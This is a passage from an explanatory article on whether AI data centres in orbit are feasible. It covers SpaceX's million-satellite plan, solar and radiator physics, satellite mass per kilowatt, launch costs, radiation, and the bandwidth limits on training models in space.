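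A launch site review covers noise, wildlife and exhaust around that site, but the effects of a million satellites on the night sky and upper atmosphere depend on the total number. The American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency can take its concerns into account. The Secure World Foundation had recommended partial approvals in phases, with no waivers, until the government worked out standards for constellations this large. The restriction above 600 kilometers partly follows that recommendation, but it deals only with debris.

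### What a full constellation would supply

A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 gigawatts for computing. That is more than twice the 55 gigawatts that the world's data centers drew on average in 2025, and slightly more than the 108 gigawatts the IEA expects in 2030. The satellites' total could be lower if the 120-kilowatt figure is based on constant sunlight, because half of the satellites in the March layout would spend part of each orbit in the dark. But the figures for data centers on the ground include cooling and other overhead, so their computers used less than 55 gigawatts in 2025.

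SpaceX's last satellites are not due until 2040. If data centers' electricity use keeps growing at about 14 percent a year after 2030, it will pass 400 gigawatts by 2040, and the full constellation would cover about a third of that growth since 2025. Even if SpaceX met every deadline, most of the growth in computing would happen on the ground, unless other companies also launched on a huge scale or demand grew more slowly.

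SpaceX is also building data centers on the ground, and for now its orbital plans add to these rather than replace them. Its chief financial officer said in September that the company aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centers on Earth by 2027, Griessel reports. It would take 42,000 to 83,000 AI1 satellites to supply that much power.

SpaceX hopes to move much faster than the license requires. Musk has said the first AI1 could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027, and Marcy notes that the company's application describes adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, that would mean launching about 830,000 satellites annually. About 16,000 active satellites were in orbit in 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Canales reports that SpaceX's goal would take thousands of flights a year by Starship, the company's large new rocket.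 US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 a year, and Starship had reached orbit twice by the start of December 2026.

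## Power and cooling in a vacuum

A megawatt of computing, or about eight AI1 satellites, is a convenient example for tracing energy from sunlight to waste heat. Collecting the sunlight and shedding the heat both require hardware, and every kilogram of it adds to the launch cost.

### What a panel collects

*Why we should train AI in space*, a Starcloud white paper (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), estimates that a solar array in orbit generates more than five times as much energy as the same array on Earth. Most of the advantage comes from constant sunlight. The paper puts the capacity factor, or average output as a share of maximum output, at 24 percent for the median American solar farm and 95 percent for an array in orbit, a fourfold difference. Sunlight above the atmosphere is also about 40 percent stronger than full sun on the ground, which raises the total advantage to about 5.5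 times.

The ratio of a solar panel's output in orbit to its output on Earth depends heavily on the site on Earth. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's paper on Project Suncatcher, gives a figure of up to eight for a panel at middle latitudes. Quartz (2026) attributes the difference between estimates to the choice of solar farm. By Starcloud's method, the ratio is 4.6 for Arizona's farms, which have a capacity factor of about 29 percent, and more than eight for a cloudy northern site at 15 percent. The sevenfold advantage calculated earlier from Bardi's figure compares orbit with sunlight on flat ground, but many large solar farms collect more by turning their panels to follow the Sun.

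These averages don't show that power in orbit is also steadier, which may matter more. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so a data center that runs on one around the clock needs many hours of battery storage or another source of power. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs small batteries at most.

### What shadow and wear take back

Turyshev estimates that new panels have to generate about 1.7 megawatts to deliver one megawatt to the computers. Pumps, pointing, communications and other equipment add 25 percent to the load. Wiring and converters lose 8 percent of what the panels produce. Short periods in shadow add about 6 percent to the power needed, and the panels lose 15 percent of their output by the end of their lives. At 300 watts per square meter, the panels have to cover 5,640 square meters, or about four-fifths of a soccer field.

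Data centers on the ground also spend power on pumps and cooling, so a fair comparison of panels leaves out that 25 percent loss. The other losses reduce an orbital panel's output from 300 watts per square meter to about 220 late in its life, while a panel of the same efficiency in Arizona averages about 64. The orbital panel then produces about 3.5 times as much power as the one in Arizona, and a little over four times as much as one at the median American solar farm.

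Turyshev's allowance for aging may be too large. Quartz reports that the International Space Station's panels have degraded more slowly than engineers predicted, at a rate similar to the half a percent a year typical on the ground. But the station flies at about 400 kilometers, where panels receive less radiation than in most of the orbits companies have requested. If orbital panels lost only half a percent a year for five years, their advantage over panels in Arizona would be about fourfold.

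Shadow is a much bigger problem outside dawn-dusk orbits. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that keeping a megawatt of computers running through a 35-minute shadow takes 5 to 10 tons of batteries. The panels also have to be larger, to run the computers and recharge the batteries in sunlight. A satellite that spends a third of its time in shadow needs about 55 percent more panel area than one in constant sunlight. Its batteries also wear out, because a satellite in low orbit drains and recharges them about 15 times a day as it crosses Earth's shadow. Half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would face some version of this problem. SpaceX could instead turn off their computers in shadow, but would lose up to a third of their working time.

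Moving to a higher orbit doesn't fully avoid Earth's shadow. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, pass through it only in certain seasons, but a crossing can last 69 minutes. Turyshev estimates that supplying power for that long takes 10 to 19 tons of batteries per megawatt.

### Getting rid of the heat

Deep space is about −270 °C, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a computer in space can lose heat only as infrared light. *Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on AI chips for satellites, explains that a powerful chip in orbit needs a large, heavy radiator, while a small heat sink in moving air can cool the same chip on the ground.

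The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface emits:

P = εσAT<sup>4</sup>

- P is the emitted power in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the area of the emitting surface in square meters.
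- T is its temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

With an emissivity of 0.9, the law gives these sizes for a radiator that sheds one megawatt:

| | 300 kelvin (27 °C) | 370 kelvin (97 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Power emitted per square meter of surface | 413 watts | 956 watts |
| Panel that emits from one side | 2,420 m² | 1,050 m² |
| Panel that emits from both sides | 1,210 m² | 520 m² |

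Because of the fourth power, raising the temperature by less than a quarter cuts the area by more than half.

Real radiators have to be larger than this because they also absorb heat. Direct sunlight would add the most, but designers can limit this by turning radiators edge-on to the Sun and coating them with materials that reflect visible light. Heat from Earth is harder to avoid, because Earth both reflects sunlight and emits infrared, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well.

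In Starcloud's white paper, Feilden and colleagues calculated that a two-sided radiator at 20 °C, with one side in sunlight, would shed 633 watts per square meter. They mistakenly assumed that its coating would reflect Earth's infrared light as well as it reflects sunlight. A reader's comment on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an article from the research organization Forethought, corrected the figure to 522 watts. The radiator would therefore have to be about a fifth larger, which complicates the design but does not rule it out.

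Turyshev allows for 150 watts of absorbed heat per square meter. This increases the area of a one-sided radiator for a megawatt from 2,420 to about 3,800 square meters at 300 kelvin, but only from 1,050 to 1,240 at 370 kelvin, because a hot radiator emits much more than it absorbs. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists solar arrays and antennas among the satellite parts that can block a radiator's view of space, and satellites in a tight cluster could also block one another.

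### From chip to radiator

Heat flows from hotter things to cooler ones, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips. In a typical design, heat passes from the chip through its package into a metal cold plate, where a liquid picks it up and carries it to the radiator. The temperature has to drop at each step. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that NVIDIA's Rubin chips run at 85 to 90 °C on the ground when the cooling liquid is at 45 °C, a drop of at least 40 degrees. NVIDIA's limit for the chips is 105 °C.

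Turyshev's radiator runs at 350 kelvin, or 77 °C. Chips 40 degrees hotter than that would be well over NVIDIA's limit, so the satellite needs a better path for heat than ground data centers use. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, quotes Musk's post that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, "are designed to operate" at 370 kelvin. That is a reasonable temperature for a chip, but the radiator would have to be cooler than the chip. At 330 kelvin, it would need nearly 60 percent more area than at 370.

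Running the chips hotter would allow a smaller radiator, but hot chips wear out sooner and waste more power, because more current leaks through their transistors and they need a higher voltage to stay stable. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 45 to 60 °C increases the energy needed per token, the unit of text a language model produces, by 29 percent and slows the chips by 14 percent. Over the same range, a radiator sheds only about 28 percent more heat per square meter, even with Turyshev's allowance for absorbed heat. If these estimates are right, the hotter satellite needs about the same radiator area and more solar panel to do the same work. But they are extrapolated from one published operating point, and nobody has tested them.

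Computers in orbit also overheat quickly when cooling fails. Turyshev calculates that a 25-kilogram computer module drawing 5 kilowatts would warm by 0.4 degrees a second without coolant, using up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The satellite has to cut the module's power within seconds, before anyone on the ground could react. Meteoroids and debris can cause such a failure by puncturing the radiator, and a bigger radiator is easier to hit. Engineers can divide the radiator into sections that close off separately, but the extra valves and pipes add weight.

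### How much a megawatt weighs

Delivering one megawatt to computers in orbit takes 5,640 square meters of solar panel, 2,500 square meters of radiator surface and 34 to 59 tons of satellite, by Turyshev's estimate. That is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk's figure is much lower, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. When he announced SpaceX's merger with xAI, he assumed 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton of satellite, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*.

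The two sides seem to largely agree on size. By Turyshev's ratios, an AI1 satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing needs about 680 square meters of panel and 300 of radiator, which would fit inside SpaceX's 70-by-20-meter outline for the satellite. They disagree mostly about how little each square meter can weigh. The table shows how Turyshev's estimate, in kilograms per kilowatt, changes with much lighter parts.

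| Part | Turyshev's base case | With lighter parts |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 5 to 30 | 5 |
| Total | 34 to 59 | 13.4 |

The lighter panels generate 500 watts per kilogram, which Gaalema and colleagues think is possible. Turyshev assumes 100 watts per kilogram, and the space station's newest panels generate about 60. The lighter radiators weigh 2 kilograms per square meter, the bottom of Turyshev's range, instead of 5. "Everything else" includes the structure, thrusters, shielding and the packaging around the computers. In Turyshev's budget for a large satellite, the packaging and its cooling connections alone weigh 3 to 12 kilograms per kilowatt, so a total of 5 for "everything else" is optimistic.

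Cutting the extra load from 25 to 10 percent and running the radiator at 370 kelvin would bring the satellite's total down to about 11 kilograms per kilowatt, still above Musk's figure of 10. To reach 10, everything except the panels and radiators would have to weigh less than 4 kilograms per kilowatt.

SpaceX's figure for AI1 is 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. It is unclear whether this is based on the satellite's peak power of 150 kilowatts or its average of 120. If it is based on the peak, AI1 weighs about 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average power. Either way, SpaceX's first design is heavier per kilowatt than Musk's target but would be much lighter than Turyshev considers realistic.

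Part of the gap comes from how people count kilowatts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starlink v2 mini, a current SpaceX internet satellite that has already flown in large numbers, weighs 575 kilograms and has panels that produce 28 kilowatts, or only about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. That is the output of new panels in full sunlight. With Turyshev's figures for losses, only about 59 percent of that power would reach a computer at the end of the satellite's life, which would raise the ratio to about 35 kilograms per kilowatt. The comparison is rough, because a Starlink satellite carries antennas where an orbital data center would carry computers and larger radiators.

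Radiators need the most improvement. Forethought estimates that radiators of the space station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for Turyshev's one-megawatt system would weigh 96 tons. Turyshev's figure of 12.5 tons assumes radiators that shed nearly eight times as much heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin and colleagues, 2025) presents a preliminary design in which a 5-kilogram radiator sheds 2 kilowatts, or 400 watts per kilogram. Engineers have made prototype materials with the right properties, but nobody has deployed radiators this light at the size needed for a megawatt.

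Repair equipment would add more weight. In the later paper, Turyshev adds robots, spare parts, replaceable modules and a reserve satellite, which brings the total to between 50 and 75 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk promised "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" in his announcement, as quoted by van Berkel. A company can leave out the repair equipment if it lets satellites lose capacity as parts fail and eventually discards them. Each satellite would be lighter, but the company would have to launch replacements sooner.

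### One panel for everything

Merging the solar panel, the computer and the radiator can save much of this weight. Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose a panel about 1.7 meters square and less than 7 millimeters thick. Solar cells cover the front. A small computer that draws one kilowatt sits behind them, separated by a narrow vacuum gap that blocks most of the cells' heat. The computer is attached to a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container holding a little water. The chips' heat boils the water, the vapor spreads across the panel and condenses, and a wick draws the liquid back. The rear face of the chamber is the radiator, and the chamber also supports the solar cells.

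Heat travels less than a meter in this design, so the satellite needs no pumps or long coolant pipes. The radiator is as large as the solar array, so it can run at about 35 °C while the chips run at about 41 °C. A puncture in one panel would disable only that panel. The proposed satellite has about 16,600 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, which would roll up for launch on Starship. It would weigh about 150 tons and supply 16 megawatts for computing. Its designers calculate 112.5 kilowatts per ton, or about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, which is slightly better than Musk's figure.

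The satellite has not been built, and nearly every part of it would have to be custom-made. The panel, including its cells, computer and radiator, is meant to weigh about 3 kilograms per square meter, while the space station's newest solar arrays weigh about 6 without any computers. The design also relies on solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a newer material without a long record in space. The design shows that 10 kilograms per kilowatt doesn't violate any law of physics, but no one knows yet whether a factory can build such panels by the million or whether they would last.

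Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect satellites to eventually merge solar panels, chips and radiators into one design. They plan to keep these parts separate in their first satellites, and they list cooling among the problems to solve in future orbital tests.

### Neither free nor impossible

SpaceX says that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that its satellites need a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground. The power needed for cooling may well be low, since a radiator has no fans or chillers, but a satellite also needs power for other things. Turyshev's figure for this extra load is 25 percent, which is within the range of 9 to 40 percent that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for American data centers, so the overall saving could be small or nothing.

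The main drawback of cooling in orbit is weight. Radiators make up more than a fifth of the mass of even the heaviest satellite in Turyshev's range. In Starcloud's white paper, Feilden and colleagues largely ignored this. Their cost table fits 40 megawatts of computers, panels and radiators into a single 100-ton launch, or 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter of Musk's figure. Later in the paper, they say the panels and radiators would need about as many launches as the computers, which contradicts the table.

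A satellite can cool itself in a vacuum by radiating heat, although some critics say this is impossible. A solar-powered satellite never has to shed more heat than its surfaces absorb, and most of that arrives as sunlight on its panels. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat panel that absorbs 82 percent of the sunlight and radiates from both sides with an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 50 °C, ignoring heat from Earth. Adding a computer to the back doesn't change the total heat, because the computer only releases energy that the panel has already absorbed, and chips can work at 50 °C. The difficulty is in concentrating a large panel's power in a small computer and then spreading the heat out again.

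The size of each satellite matters more than the number of them, because heat has to travel farther in a larger one. A thousand small satellites need a thousand times as much radiator as one, but the heat in each still travels only a few meters. A single gigawatt station would have to pump heat over hundreds of meters. Starlink satellites already shed tens of kilowatts each, and van Berkel thinks their pump-free cooling could plausibly be extended to 100 kilowatts, which is close to what AI1 needs. Building a light, durable radiator for a megawatt or more would be a much larger step.

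### Hot machines or cold ones

Today's limits come mostly from materials and chip design, but physics also sets a limit that applies to any computer. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Present chips use thousands of times more than this, so they could become much more efficient at any temperature. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less than Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

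Halving the temperature of a computer at the Landauer limit doubles the work it can do per joule. But its radiator then emits only a sixteenth as much power per square meter, so the computer needs eight times the radiator area to do the same work. Running colder therefore saves energy but requires more material.

Low Earth orbit is a poor place for very cold computers. A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 that absorbs the 150 watts per square meter Turyshev assumes cannot cool below about −40 °C, however large it is. At that temperature it emits only as much heat as it absorbs, so it cannot remove any from the computer. Very cold computers would need to be farther from Earth and well shielded from the Sun.

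They could also move away from the Sun, but sunlight weakens quickly with distance. The table is for the two-sided panel described above, with a computer that works at Landauer's limit. The last three columns give values relative to those at Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Distance from the Sun | Panel temperature | Sunlight | Computing per joule | Computing per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
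| Venus | 107 °C | 1.9 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| Earth | 50 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | −131 °C | 0.037 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| Neptune | −214 °C | 0.0011 | 5.5 | 0.006 |

At Jupiter's distance from the Sun, each joule supports more than twice as much computing as at Earth's, but the same amount of computing needs about 12 times the panel area. Near Venus's orbit, the simple panel reaches 105 °C, the limit for current chips. Machines closer to the Sun would need shaded radiators or chips that tolerate more heat.

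Where machines would settle depends on what they are short of. While most sunlight goes unused and panels are expensive to build, the best places are in the inner solar system, where each panel generates the most power. The physics of heat gives machines little reason to go far from Earth's part of the solar system until they have captured much of the Sun's light and need to get more computation out of each joule. Cold, distant computers would then start to make sense, but by that point the machines' economy would be billions of times larger than today's.

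## What launch costs, and which computing could move

An orbital data center replaces everything that surrounds the chips in a data center on the ground: the building, the grid connection, the backup power and the cooling. It saves money only if it costs less than those things do. Turyshev writes this as a break-even condition:

(L + B) × m + C<sub>link</sub> + C<sub>ops</sub> ≤ C<sub>ground</sub>

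- L is the price of launching one kilogram to the satellite's orbit.
- B is the cost of building and testing one kilogram of satellite.
- m is the mass per kilowatt, meaning the kilograms launched for each kilowatt that reaches the computers.
- C<sub>link</sub> is the cost per kilowatt of communicating with the ground.
- C<sub>ops</sub> is the cost per kilowatt of operating, insuring and disposing of the satellites.
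- C<sub>ground</sub> is the price of a kilowatt's worth of building, power equipment and cooling on the ground.

The chips are on neither side, because their owner has to buy them in either place.

Turyshev puts the ground cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region, the cooling system and the amount of backup power. To match that, a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, near the light end of Turyshev's range, can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9, its main rocket today, is $74 million for up to 22 tons, or about $3,360 per kilogram. Launch alone therefore costs 3.4 to 13.5 times the limit. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

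Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching 1,000 AI chips on a dedicated Falcon 9 would cost about $74,000 per chip, roughly twice the $30,000 to $40,000 price of an NVIDIA H100.

### Starship's record and price

Cheaper launches depend on Starship, which SpaceX designed so that both of its stages can return and fly again. As Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, recounts, its first 13 flights were all intentionally suborbital. Four of Starship's 15 flights took place between May and November 2026:

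- On May 22, SpaceX flew the first of its larger Version 3 rockets. Several engines failed to run properly as the booster tried to return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026).
- On July 24, a Starship released working Starlink satellites for the first time, as Boyle (2026), in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*, reports.
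- On September 28, a Starship reached orbit for the first time. One of the upper stage's six engines had quit early, and SpaceX's commentator had already announced that the flight would stay suborbital. David (2026), in *SpaceX Report*, relays the company's explanation that the other five engines burned for longer to make up the lost thrust.
- On November 14, the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, after 22 and a half hours in flight. SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026).

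This is fast progress, but it is little evidence about cost, because the savings depend on flying the same hardware many times with little work between flights, and SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages from one flight. Each of the two orbital flights carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, or about 52 tons at van Berkel's figure of two tons per satellite.

SpaceX has published a list price for Falcon 9 but only a target for Starship, $100 per kilogram. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the company projects a 99 percent fall in the cost of reaching orbit. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, expects full reuse to cut SpaceX's internal launch costs by about 80 percent at scale. Applied to the Falcon 9 list price as a rough guide, these forecasts give about $34 and $670 per kilogram. A launch cost of $34 would leave most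 of Turyshev's allowance for building the satellite, but $670 would use up all of it unless ground costs were near the top of the range.

The number of flights matters as much as the price. In August, Musk said SpaceX could be launching Starship at least once a day "probably a year from now" (Fortune, 2026). Since May, SpaceX has launched one about every two months.

SpaceX was more careful in its documents for investors. It warned that orbital computing might not become commercially viable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). In its *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company said that its growth strategy depends on developing Starship "at scale." Van Berkel also quotes a warning that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine."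 Such warnings are routine, but they show that the company will not commit to Musk's forecast that the cheapest AI computing will be in space by early 2029.

### Light satellites and cheap launches

Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt changes the result more than any likely fall in launch prices. The table repeats the break-even calculation for both masses, leaving out communications and operations. It then subtracts a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which several forecasters hope for, to show how much is left to build each kilogram of satellite.

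| Ground cost per kilowatt | Launch and build, at 40 kg/kW | Build only, at 40 kg/kW | Launch and build, at 10 kg/kW | Build only, at 10 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $250 | $50 | $1,000 | $800 |
| $20,000 | $500 | $300 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $4,000 | $3,800 |

If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt and launch costs $200 per kilogram, launch comes to only $2,000 per kilowatt, and manufacturing the satellite becomes the main expense. The builder would have to make solar panels, radiators, lasers and thrusters for between $800 and $3,800 per kilogram. Very light parts often cost more per kilogram, so a company may not be able to achieve both the low mass and the low manufacturing cost.

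van Berkel uses the same favorable assumptions for a whole gigawatt. It would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch, while a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion. The comparison flatters orbit, because the ground figure includes $12 billion to $20 billion of computing hardware and the launch figure includes no satellites. Without the computers, the ground data center costs about $23 billion to $40 billion, which would leave $2,100 to $3,800 per kilogram for building satellites. Even that may be generous. The analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, that van Berkel cites for these costs found that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership, a much larger share than in van Berkel's table. If they do, there is less ground infrastructure for a satellite to replace.

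Ten thousand tons is also more than SpaceX has launched since 2023. It has launched about 7,400 tons in that time, more than 80 percent of everything the world sent to orbit, according to the company's prospectus as reported by Fortune (2026).

Google's researchers also settled on $200 per kilogram in their Suncatcher paper, and they think launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. They compared the cost of launching a satellite's power supply with the cost of a data center's electricity. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink v2 mini would cost about $4,100 per kilowatt, or about $820 a year over five years. That is roughly similar to the cost of electricity for a data center on the ground, which is about $600 per kilowatt a year in van Berkel's table. Google's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so computing in orbit starts to be worth a detailed estimate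 at that launch price but isn't necessarily cheaper.

SpaceX's own data centers on the ground may be the hardest competition for orbital ones. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the company's prospectus put the cost of its first two Colossus II computing clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That is $2,700 per kilowatt, apparently without the chips. To match it, a satellite weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt could cost at most $270 per kilogram to build and launch, and one weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt at most $68. SpaceX removed the figure from the later filing, and few companies build as cheaply. But SpaceX also has the best chance of making orbit cheap, and it seems to have the least to save by moving its computing there.

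Speed is a better argument for orbit than cost. Morningstar reports that the AI company Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Even if that contract used all of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had in the middle of 2026, it would bring in more than $10,000 a year per kilowatt. A customer with chips but no grid connection could therefore lose as much in one year of waiting as the low end of Turyshev's ground cost, so it might be sensible to pay for an expensive satellite that was ready sooner. But SpaceX increased its capacity on the ground from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, so a company that is good at finding power quickly doesn't need to leave Earth to get it.

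### Why free sunlight saves so little

Energy is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In van Berkel's table, a one-gigawatt data center uses about $600 million of energy a year, or $3 billion over five years. Building and running it for those five years costs about $40 billion to $65 billion, so free electricity would save 5 to 8 percent.

Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, repeat a claim that electricity makes up a much larger share, 40 to 60 percent of a data center's annual expenses. That can also be true, because it refers to running costs. In van Berkel's table, energy makes up about two-thirds of running costs, but these are small compared with the price of the chips and the building.

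Thummala and Falco also repeat a calculation in which a Falcon 9 carries one ton of solar panels to orbit for $2.5 million. The panels supply 500 kilowatts, or $5,000 per kilowatt, about the same as on the ground. It counts only the cost of launching the panels and assumes they weigh 2 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with about 17 in Turyshev's design.

Starcloud is aiming for a price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour with a 200-kilowatt satellite, according to The Next Web. Running without a break for five years, the satellite would deliver 8.8 million kilowatt-hours, worth about $440,000 at that price. That sum would have to cover building and launching everything except the chips. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellite would weigh two tons, and launching it would cost $6.7 million at the Falcon 9 list price.

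### Five years without repairs

Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. A data center's building, substation and cooling plant can outlast several generations of chips. Turyshev's condition compares purchase prices, so it does not account for how much longer the building lasts than the satellite.

As a rough correction, suppose that ground infrastructure costs $20,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, and that electricity costs $600 a year per kilowatt. Ignoring interest, each kilowatt on the ground then costs about $1,930 a year, or $9,700 over a satellite's five-year life. To match that, building and launching the satellite could cost at most about $240 per kilogram if it weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or $970 if it weighs 10. These limits are roughly half the figures in the table, even though the calculation now fully counts the savings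 from free sunlight in orbit.

Some satellites will also fail early, and nobody will come to fix them. Turyshev measures this with a penalty, the factor by which failures raise the cost of each year of computing:

penalty = λT / (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)

Here λ is the satellite failure rate per year and T is the planned life in years. With a failure rate of 10 percent a year and a five-year life, the penalty is 1.27, so the owner must buy 27 percent more satellites to do the same work. At 20 percent a year, the penalty is 1.58.

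The penalty also applies to the chips, although they drop out of the break-even condition. Van Berkel's table implies $12,000 to $20,000 of computing hardware per kilowatt, so buying 27 percent more costs $3,200 to $5,400, while five years of free electricity saves $3,000. Data centers on the ground also lose chips, but technicians can replace them. If one satellite in ten fails each year, the losses could therefore cancel the entire saving on electricity.

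Chips also go out of date. If the best chips on the ground improve by 20 percent a year, Turyshev's penalty rises from 1.27 to 1.93. This overstates the disadvantage of orbit, since chips on the ground become obsolete at the same rate. Orbit does add a delay between building a satellite and switching it on. A satellite's owner also throws away working panels and radiators with the old chips, while an owner on the ground can put new chips in the same building.

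### Radiation

Radiation in orbit wears out electronics as the dose builds up over the years, and single particles can flip a bit in memory or crash a processor. Spacecraft traditionally use chips hardened against radiation. These are slower and several generations behind, and van Berkel considers them too costly for AI, so orbital data centers will have to use nearly ordinary chips.

Google tested one of its AI chips by firing a beam of protons at it. In Suncatcher's orbit, a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory was its most sensitive part, and it began to malfunction only at about 2,000 rads. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads.

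The result is encouraging, but it depends on the shielding. Turyshev gives about 5,000 rads over five years for a similar orbit behind only a few millimeters of aluminum, well above the level at which the memory began to behave irregularly. At 1,200 kilometers, the dose is 12,000 to 20,000 rads. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so designers can put it around the chips but not across a panel meant to weigh 3 kilograms per square meter in total.

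Software can deal with most single-particle errors by saving its work regularly and returning to the last saved copy after an error. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost to each error. A satellite that saves for one minute every hour spends 1.7 percent of its time saving. If it has one serious error a day that takes five minutes to fix, it loses those five minutes plus, on average, the half hour of work since the last save, or 2.4 percent of the day. A satellite working alone can tolerate the combined loss of about 4 percent.

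### Why training needs so many connections

Training creates an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference uses the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Both run on the same kinds of chips, but they need very different networks.

van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with a cluster of 8,000 satellites, each about as powerful as a rack and a few hundred meters from its neighbors. Both train a language model with a trillion parameters. In the simplest arrangement, every rack holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. At the end of each step, all the racks have to average their proposed changes to the parameters, so that the copies stay identical. Then the next step can begin.

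The averaging sends huge amounts of data across the whole network. Ground data centers handle this with layers of switches and a vast number of cables, which give any half of the racks a fast path to the other half. Each satellite in van Berkel's model has lasers pointing only at its four or six nearest neighbors, so data has to hop between satellites.

A useful measure of such a network is how much data it can carry per second between its two halves. Van Berkel estimates that training does about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses between them. Multiplying that number by the bytes carried per second gives the fastest training speed the connections allow, here in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second.

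| | Ground data center | Satellites in a cube | Satellites in a flat grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data between halves, per second | 28,800 terabytes | 10 terabytes | 2.25 terabytes |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 600 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds |
| Training speed | 2,000 exaflops | 5 exaflops | 1.1 exaflops |

Training in orbit runs 400 to 1,800 times slower than on the ground because the laser links limit its speed, leaving the chips idle more than 99 percent of the time. On the ground, the chips are the limit and the network has spare capacity. Van Berkel calls the model crude and treats a hundredfold increase in cost as a rough indication. He concludes that competitive training of the largest AI models in orbit is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

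Errors add to the problem. If each satellite had one serious error a day, a job running on 8,000 of them would encounter an error about every 11 seconds, and every satellite might have to return to the last saved copy of the work. Operators would need ways to keep an error on one satellite from disrupting the others.

### Better lasers and looser training

People who expect training to move to orbit can dispute several of these assumptions. The lasers in van Berkel's model carry 100 gigabits per second, like those on current Starlink satellites. Google's satellites would fly much closer together than Starlink's, and a laser's light spreads out less over a short distance, so each link can carry far more. Google has sent 800 gigabits per second each way in a laboratory and is aiming for about 10,000. With links that fast, the cube could train at up to 500 exaflops, a quarter of the ground data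 center's speed, and the flat grid at about 110.

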